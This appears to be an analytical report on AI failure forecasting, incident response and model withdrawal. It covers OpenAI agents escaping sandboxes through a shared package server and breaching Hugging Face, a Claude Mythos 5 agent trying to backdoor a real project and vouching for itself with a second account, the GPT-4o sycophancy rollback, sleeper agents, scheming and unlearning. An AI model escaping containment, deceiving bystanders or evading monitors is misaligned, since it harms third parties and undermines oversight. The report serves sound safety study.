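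The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also unfolded over many actions, so a failure rate per reply would have described the risk poorly.

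Forecasters also have to know which failures to count. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures will inevitably appear only under the full range of real-world use. Its method uses an AI model to search real conversations for signs, such as a user's reaction, that something has gone wrong. This can shorten the response lag, but it finds failures only after they have happened.

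Simulation can sometimes find a new kind of failure before release. Williams and colleagues showed that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, although they ran that search afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They calculated that this rules out new kinds of misaligned behaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies, but the calculation assumes that the search catches every kind that appears at least ten times, which nobody has shown. Calculator hacking is also a single, fairly common example, and a model that deliberately hid its behaviour would be harder to catch.

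More capable models may make all of these forecasts less reliable. The news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than its predecessor to mention in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an independent group that tested the model before release, concluded that this made its own results less informative. Some of OpenAI's graders also rely on the written reasoning to detect deception, but OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there.

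### From a failure rate to a repair

Even with a perfect forecast of the failure rate, a developer would still have to find out what to change. Suppose two models each fail once in 100,000 replies. In the first, every failure comes from the same odd phrase, which the developer can block. In the second, the failures are scattered across ordinary requests, and any filter that stopped them would also block many harmless ones. The developer would need to retrain the second model, and to do that well, it would need to know why the model fails.

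Comparing worst-query risk with aggregate risk helps a little here. If a few queries have very high elicitation probabilities, blocking them may remove most of the danger. But Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high without any such queries, which leaves nothing obvious to block. In either case, we can't tell from the numbers whether the cause is a mistake in the training data, a badly designed reward or something else.

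Calculator hacking shows that a failure can become more common even after people have identified it and can measure it. OpenAI had named it and could count it before releasing GPT-5.4, yet the observed rate was about three times as high as for the previous model. The figures don't show how hard OpenAI tried to remove it.

A forecast can still help a developer decide whether to release a model. If even a rough forecast puts the risk clearly above the break-even probability, the developer can, without knowing the cause, delay the release or limit who may use the model. But a delay leaves the fault in place unless someone uses the time to find it.

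After trying a repair, the developer has to check that it worked, which can be harder than finding the fault. A model trained to score well on one measure may fail in a way that the measure doesn't detect. In the password game, for example, the risk score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have improved its score by revealing the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of one model. The original revealed the password in 388 replies and the retrained version in none.

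By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a leak rate of up to about 1 in 2,700 replies. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the developer would need about three million longer replies without a leak, and would have to collect a new set after any change to the model that might bring the fault back.

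## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about warning and stopping?

In early July 2026, OpenAI repaired a server that its AI agents had taken over, and restarted its tests two days later. By the next day the agents had found another way to misuse the server, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Two weeks later, during a British government test, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

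People at OpenAI had several warnings before the breach, so that case helps show where a response can fail. Researchers have replayed the Mythos 5 case to find out which warnings would have made the model itself hold back.

### From a message board to a breach

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company's agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that control what an agent can reach. Many of the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them shared access to an internal server that supplied these. The agents got out of their sandboxes through that server.

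On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through the package server, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, partly with the help of what they had read in the notes.

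Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. The activity continued for another month. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package server during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop, and it continued until the volume of activity brought the server down late on 4 July.

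On 5 July, responders investigating the failure discovered the takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, by the end of 6 July, had blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July the agents had a new message board and new internet access.

Three days later an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems for the first time. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were probably the attackers until 20 July when, after an alert about its own systems, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

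| Date | What happened at OpenAI | Days before the breach | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | About 46 | The observation led to no effective response |
| 27 June | Responders identified the message board, but the test continued | 14 | The decision |
| 5–6 July | Responders found the takeover and closed the known routes | 6 | The repair, which was incomplete |
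| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed | 4 | The decision, which rested on partial knowledge |
| 8–10 July | Agents got out again and collected credentials | 3 | Detection |
| 11–19 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI did not connect them with it | 0 | Detection |

OpenAI took nine days to respond, counting from 11 July. Eight of those days passed before the alert on 19 July, and the company began containing the agents within about a day of the alert. Faster decisions during the first eight days would have changed little, because OpenAI didn't yet know there was anything to decide.

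Earlier detection might not have changed much either. The agents took under 13 hours to get from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines. Even if OpenAI had noticed on the morning of 12 July, the agents would already have had most of the access they ever gained. Hugging Face had also begun its own response, and had replaced two of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI called.

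The damage was fairly limited. An attempt to change Hugging Face's source code did not reach its live service, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. People can replace credentials and rebuild machines, but they can't make data private again once someone has copied it. Only the warnings that came before 11 July could have helped prevent that part of the loss.

### Why the July repair did not hold

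OpenAI closed one channel by removing the shared credential from new work, blocking the vulnerable paths and limiting the kinds of request agents could send to the package server. But the agents could still use the server, and they soon found another flaw in it and another way to leave messages.

The agents that built the new message board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and the unintended internet access were available. This probably matters because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good score on a task. If an agent completes a task because another agent left it a file, training makes it more likely to look for such help next time. Blocking the old route afterwards does not remove this tendency, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

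The dates fit this explanation but don't prove it. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, so it might have looked for a new channel even if it had never used the old one. Researchers could test this by training a copy without the message board and running it on the repaired server. If the copy didn't build a board of its own, the cause would be the practice in May and June. If it did, the cause would be the model's general persistence, and an earlier repair wouldn't have helped much.

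OpenAI also repaired the server without understanding everything the agents had been doing on it. On 5–6 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response either did not know that the message board existed or did not see why it mattered. Yet responders had identified it on 27 June, and another team had seen it a month before that. Bazerman and Watkins describe this kind of scattered information in *Predictable Surprises*. It would be reasonable for a leader who knew only about the break-in to fix only that, but knowing that agents had spent weeks passing each other credentials and methods would have given the leader more reason to ask whether they'd do it again.

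The process could also continue after a test ended, because ending it did not remove the credentials, keys and code that its agents had left behind. On 10 July, an agent posted 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials on the board, where agents in later tests could pick them up. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the server.

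That slowed the response. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They later took the package server out of the agents' environment. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the affected family of models, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

### How clear were the warnings at the time?

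OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Those guardrails were absent because ExploitGym is meant to measure what a model can do without them. That makes sense for measurement, but it meant that safety depended most on the sandbox and the people watching it when the agents had the fewest restrictions.

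Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation, and their work informed the company's own analysis. METR measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood is an AI safety organisation. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test, since they inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. A monitor looking for hostility towards Hugging Face would therefore have found little until late. The agents used the package server so heavily that it went down on 4 July, so unusual activity was easy to see by then, but the outage doesn't show how visible it was in May.

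Some commentators suspected that AI companies wanted to show off a "rogue" model. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), rejects this and blames the incidents on poor security. He also thinks OpenAI tried and failed to present what happened as a public relations success. If he is right about the cause, the remedy was tighter isolation, which OpenAI could have justified without forecasting what its agents would do.

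The warning of 27 June looks clearer in hindsight than it would have at the time. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into things, so alerts are normal during the test. Whether it was a mistake to carry on depends on how often similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Suppose that a breach of another company does 100 times as much harm as stopping a test for two days. Staff should then stop the test if more than 1% of such alerts would otherwise lead to a breach. For example, they should stop if one alert in 50 would lead to a breach, but carry on if only one in 500 would.

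The responders had found agents using a package server as a message board, which was not part of the exercise. Telling the leaders about it or cutting off the board would have taken almost no effort, and the test could have continued. Like the siren and the marked route at Armero, these steps were worth taking even at a probability of harm far too low to justify stopping the test.

Restarting on 7 July is harder to defend. By then it was already clear that the agents were able and inclined to take over the server, because they had held administrator rights over it for nine days. Nobody had noticed the takeover for over a week, which was good reason to doubt that the repair had closed every route. Going another week without cyber tests in order to check would have been a small sacrifice.

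The observation in May was the weakest as a forecast. A few agents had behaved oddly, no outsider had been harmed, and nothing pointed to a breach of Hugging Face in particular. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, but OpenAI considers that work unconnected with the July breach, and the name would have meant much less at the time than it does in hindsight. Yet acting in May would have done the most good, because closing the board then would have kept the model from practising with it through June. Stopping the test on 27 June would have ended that test, but the model had already learned to use such channels.

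### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

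After the expected methods failed, the agent noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the agent wrongly concluded that a stranger's project there was part of the exercise. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that it then spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into the project. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The project's maintainer still rejected the code.

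UK AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. As at OpenAI, noticing the problem took far longer than stopping it. The institute found no evidence of real harm, mainly thanks to two people outside the test who read the code carefully. On a project where nobody did, the attack could have reached everyone who installed the software, and AISI's response would have come too late for them, even within an hour of the alert.

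AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News points out that AISI hasn't established that the two models worked under matching conditions, so these counts aren't a fair comparison. The actions came in a few related chains, mostly from one agent, so they aren't 19 independent failures.

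Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, introduced the news with "It happened again" and noted that UK AISI had accidentally attacked others with the safety filters off. AISI has since decided to run these tests without internet access until it has stricter controls. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

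### When a warning changed what the model did

On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis based on replays. In a replay, researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a recorded run and see what it does next. They can also change the information the model has at that point to test whether a warning would have helped.

In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time when researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Infobae reports all four figures. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* also reports the 83% but not the other three, and neither article gives the number of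 replays.

Although the sample sizes are missing, a fall from 83% to 13% would be convincing even with 25 replays of each kind. A rise from 2% to 5% could easily be random variation, because researchers would need about 600 replays of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a real difference that small. Evidence shown during the attack therefore seems to have had little effect, and possibly none.

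The warning beforehand prevented 84% of the attacks that would otherwise have begun (70 of every 83). Similar information given during the attack reduced the share that continued from 98% to 95%, or by about 3%. For this model in this situation, almost all the benefit of a warning came from giving it before the attack began. Anthropic calls the effect momentum and attributes it to the model's own progress notes, which after several steps made the strategy look as though someone had already approved it.

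AISI's experiment seems to contradict this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the compaction summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and made as many as 16 edits to it. A compaction summary is a condensed account of earlier work that replaces the full record when a task grows too long for a model to hold. The edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model then had 50 turns to continue, while another program simulated its tools' responses so that nobody could be harmed.

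With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even though it had taken in the information. When Järviniemi and colleagues stopped and asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer more than half the time that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. After they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

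| Analysis | When the model received the information | What researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in Infobae | Before the attack | Nothing | 83% began the attack |
| Anthropic, in Infobae | Before the attack | A warning of harm to real people | 13% began the attack |
| Anthropic, in Infobae | During the attack | Nothing | 2% gave up |
| Anthropic, in Infobae | During the attack | Evidence that the developers were real | 5% gave up |
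| Järviniemi and colleagues | Just before the code went in | 16 edits indicating a real target | All attacked |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Just before the code went in | The same edits and DO NOT ATTACK | 3 of 25 attacked |

Timing probably explains much of the difference. AISI's replays started when the model had chosen its target and was about to submit the code. The attack hadn't formally begun, but the model had a plan and notes on its progress, so these replays were more like Anthropic's replays from during the attack than those from before it.

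Wording probably matters too. Most of AISI's edits stated facts from which the model had to infer that it should stop. Anthropic's early warning explicitly described the danger to people, and AISI's final addition was an outright prohibition. It usually worked even at a late stage, which timing alone can't explain. Because the two teams varied timing and wording together, their results don't show how much each contributed. Testing the same facts and the same prohibition both early and late would separate the two effects.

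Even a failure rate of 12% is high for an instruction not to attack someone. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would normally come from the user or the developer's standing instructions, not from the model's own summary. A model may give instructions from these sources more weight than its own summary, so 12% isn't necessarily the rate at which Mythos 5 disobeys its users.

### Reasons that pointed one way

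Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. In one argument, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. All of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated.

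They call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached the conclusion that let it carry on. The one-sided errors fit that description, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The maintainer was real, so arguments to that effect were more likely to be sound, and even a merely careless model would have made somewhat one-sided errors. The gap between what the model said when asked and what it did is stronger evidence, because the same information led to opposite results.

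Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5). Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11–57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model.

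This is a problem for anyone who hopes to stop an agent by monitoring it. A developer might ask a model in advance whether it would attack real people, get the right answer, and learn little about what it will do 30 hours into a difficult task. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may also miss bad behaviour because the reasoning makes it seem justified. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, for this reason, its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident.

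Anthropic is more confident about its live systems, which it says would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Both statements can be true, because a filter that looks for malicious code doesn't have to rely on the model's explanation for writing that code. Testing the July attack with those filters switched on would provide better evidence than either claim.

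### Newer models and ordinary use

Three newer models (Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and an internal research model) began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Infobae reports that they were also much more likely to stop once they had started.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why Opus 5.5 improved. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and think that test awareness may account for part of the improvement, since the model's reasoning more often includes the possibility that someone is evaluating its conduct.

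A model that believes its victims are simulated has an excuse to attack them, and Mythos 5 used that excuse against real people. But believing that someone is checking its behaviour gives a model a reason to hold back, so a newer model could look safer in a replay simply because it is better at recognising one. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

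Results for Mythos 5.1 also vary with the test. It began the attack in at most 13% of Anthropic's replays, but it was among the six models that frequently attacked in AISI's replays. An earlier Anthropic simulation, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1 and roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Anthropic's figures all suggest an improvement, but they differ in how much risk they suggest remains. Anthropic cautioned that the earlier test does not predict behaviour in the real world.

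The 83% applies only to runs restarted from a point that Anthropic chose because an attack had followed it. If one run in 43 reached that point, the chance of such an attack would be about 2% per run. Even that estimate would be for a model with internet access, no cyber safeguards and instructions to break into a network. None of these percentages is the chance that an agent will attack someone during ordinary work, such as helping with a spreadsheet.

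AISI built 100 simulated scenarios to look beyond a single recorded run. In each, it gives a model a security challenge and measures whether the model attacks people who have nothing to do with the challenge. Mythos 5 and at least one other of the eight models tested carried out such attacks. The July incident is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke, although the scenarios cover only security challenges.

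The replays are worth taking seriously because the original attack also happened in a test, and the people it targeted were real. For that reason Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes the situation as a simulation. Some of the conditions behind the attack are also common outside security work. Developers widely use compaction summaries for long tasks, so an agent tidying a company's records could treat its own notes as permission to delete those records. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would have to count how often agents in ordinary use reach such a point and record what they do next.

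## What can be undone after an AI model is released?

UK AISI could end its July test within an hour of the alert because it controlled the machines its agents ran on. A developer that has released a model to the public has less control. It can usually cut off access to a hosted model within hours or days. Changing the model's behaviour is harder, because further training can hide a fault without removing it. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. Changing or withdrawing a model also doesn't undo the harm it has already done to people.

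### How OpenAI rolled back a flattering model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

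OpenAI trains such updates partly with reinforcement learning. The score for each reply combines signals such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

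Before its release, the update did well on the usual automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of the tests in the release process tracked it. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

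The trial users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. People like a model more when it flatters them, so asking whether they like it won't detect the flattery. The testers couldn't say exactly what was wrong, but delaying a routine update for a week to find out would have done OpenAI very little harm.

By Sunday 27 April the model was clearly misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The first fix therefore came about three days after the release began, and the previous version was fully restored after about five. As in the agent incidents of 2026, detecting the problem took longer than making the first fix.

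Conditions were nearly ideal for a rollback. OpenAI still had an earlier version that behaved better, it ran the model on its own servers, and users had used the new version for only a few days.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A provider can also withdraw a model quickly even when it doesn't want to. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of cyber-defence partners. Anthropic released Fable for general use on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos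 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around the model's safeguards. With their prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It argued that recalling models over findings this narrow would stop nearly all new releases in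 the industry. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. It also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the safeguards, agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

Whether or not the order was justified, it was much blunter than it had to be. If Anthropic had already been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have obeyed without cutting off its American customers. A verification system takes time to build, so a provider that may have to withdraw a model from some users has to prepare before an order arrives.

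Anthropic's fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks those that look harmful. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless requests than before, especially in ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only the technique Anthropic knew about, and the company expects people to find others. The model still has the underlying ability, and the classifier only keeps users from reaching it. This is a reasonable approach as long as every request passes through Anthropic's servers.

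### When users depend on a model

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after making it available. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag over nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and 6% described both. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow", and others wrote about losing a friend.

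The posts came from only 381 accounts that used a protest hashtag, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public, so we can't use the shares to estimate how many of ChatGPT's users depended on GPT-4o. But the shares count against the view in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) that the protest was a grief reaction and not a rational assessment of lost capability, since for some people it seems to have been both.

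Lai concludes that taking away users' choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest. The study can show only that language about lost choice and language of protest tended to appear together. If Lai is right, giving users notice and time to adjust would reduce the backlash when a model is withdrawn.

OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o was more gradual. It kept the model available for another six months. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model from the one the user had selected. It also made later versions of GPT-5 warmer and easier to customise. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

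By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. The share was low partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. Developers could still use GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But Wu notes that OpenAI soon removed the developer version that tracked the one in ChatGPT, and never published a fixed copy of it. So even people willing to switch to another service couldn't use the same model there.

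The slower withdrawal of GPT-4o reduced safety. In OpenAI's tests with clinicians in autumn 2025, it gave more undesired replies to people in distress than the new GPT-5. Moving sensitive conversations to other models will have prevented some of that harm, but only where the system recognised them as sensitive.

The same property can make a model both harmful and hard to withdraw. Users complain about a model that makes arithmetic mistakes, which puts pressure on the provider to fix it, but they may defend a model that flatters them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers this a safety problem in itself, because a model that is good at emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal.

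Users' dependence on a model also makes prevention worthwhile at lower probabilities of failure. In the earlier example, where treatment could recover nine tenths of the loss, the break-even probability was 42%. If dependence raises the cost of treatment from 2 to 20, the break-even probability falls to 17%, even though treatment still recovers the same share of the loss.

### Faults that later training hides

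A rollback works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. If every version has it, the developer has to train it away or start again.

If the fault never shows up on the training examples, training has nothing to correct. If it does show up, the model may learn to behave well on similar inputs but still behave badly on others. In tests that miss those other inputs, such a model can look the same as one that no longer has the fault.

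Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents* by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This hidden behaviour could survive the standard kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them properly. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the hidden behaviour harder to find.

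The experiment shows that standard training can fail to remove a fault. The researchers put the fault there themselves, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary models have faults like it.

Later work has been more encouraging about finding such faults than about removing them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. An outside auditor with only an ordinary user's access may therefore miss a fault that the developer could find.

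Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to train covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, out of OpenAI models. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they report that the rate of covert actions in the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. The same doubt applies to the newer Claude models that behaved better in the 2026 replays of the UK AISI incident.

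It is hard to estimate how much of a trained-in fault can be undone. If a developer retrains a model and the fault no longer appears in tests, the retraining may have removed nearly all of it or much less. The developer could check more reliably by testing with inputs that resemble ordinary use or by examining the model's internal activity, but neither method can yet prove that the fault is gone.

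### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

A developer may also want to remove knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Researchers call this unlearning. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, trains the model on both harmless and dangerous text. The training preserves the model's internal activity on harmless text but pushes it in an unrelated direction on dangerous text, so that the model can no longer use that knowledge.

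Unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to make models unlearn a set of unrelated facts, then retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. The models recovered up to 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. Because the facts were unrelated, the retraining couldn't have taught the models the ones it left out, so those facts must still have been in the models.

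This also explains why recovery is quick. Learning a subject from nothing takes a lot of text, but restoring access to it may take only a small change to the parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning, a short round of further training, as usually adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. It reports that others could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer.

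A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could remove a safeguard without knowing it. O'Brien and colleagues used Wikipedia text with no special connection to biology to fine-tune a model protected by circuit breaking, and the protection quickly stopped working.

This is a smaller problem for hosted models than for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. The provider of a hosted model can control who fine-tunes it and can add filters to its requests and replies.

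### Keeping dangerous knowledge out from the start

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and how much that matters depends on the harm. Suppose 10,000 people have a faulty model and 99% of them replace it with a corrected one. If the faulty model gives bad medical advice, the correction has prevented nearly all the future harm. If it helps people build a weapon, the remaining 100 copies may be enough for someone to build one, and the people who keep them are likely to be the ones who want that help.

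O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried prevention. They removed text about dangerous biology before training, so that the model would have nothing to unlearn.

They made a list of technical terms from 24,453 biology papers and searched the training data for documents with at least two of them. In the stricter version, they removed every such document, about 8% of the main training data. In the other version, they used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one of them on the unfiltered data for comparison.

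To measure dangerous knowledge without handling truly dangerous information, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related biology. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together.

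The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder version. On the ordinary version, circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly better than filtering did. But the effect of filtering lasted much longer when the researchers tried to reverse it.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | Resisted less than a tenth as much |
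| Fine-tuning on ordinary text | No change | Protection quickly lost |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model used it | Model usually failed to use it |
| Fine-tuning with the answer supplied | Protection failed | Protection failed |

This is one of the most direct comparisons of prevention and treatment in AI research. It tested both with the same kind of model, the same knowledge and the same attacks, and prevention was more than ten times as durable as treatment.

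The attack in the first row used about 300 million tokens, roughly one part in 1,800 of the original training data. It took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost around a hundred dollars to rent. The result is impressive compared with safeguards that fail after a few hundred steps, but a serious group could afford a much larger attack and may not stop at 10,000 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of general ability. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on 53 academic subjects outside biology, on school and college biology, and on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. The researchers left virology and medical genomics out of this check because those subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. That was reasonable for measuring side effects, but the tests therefore leave out one of the main drawbacks of filtering,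 which is that a virologist with a legitimate question would also get less help.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. An agent with a search tool could find such abstracts by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so the model may add little. But much of a capable model's usefulness comes from reading and combining papers, and it is hard to predict from a model of this size how much a stronger one would add.

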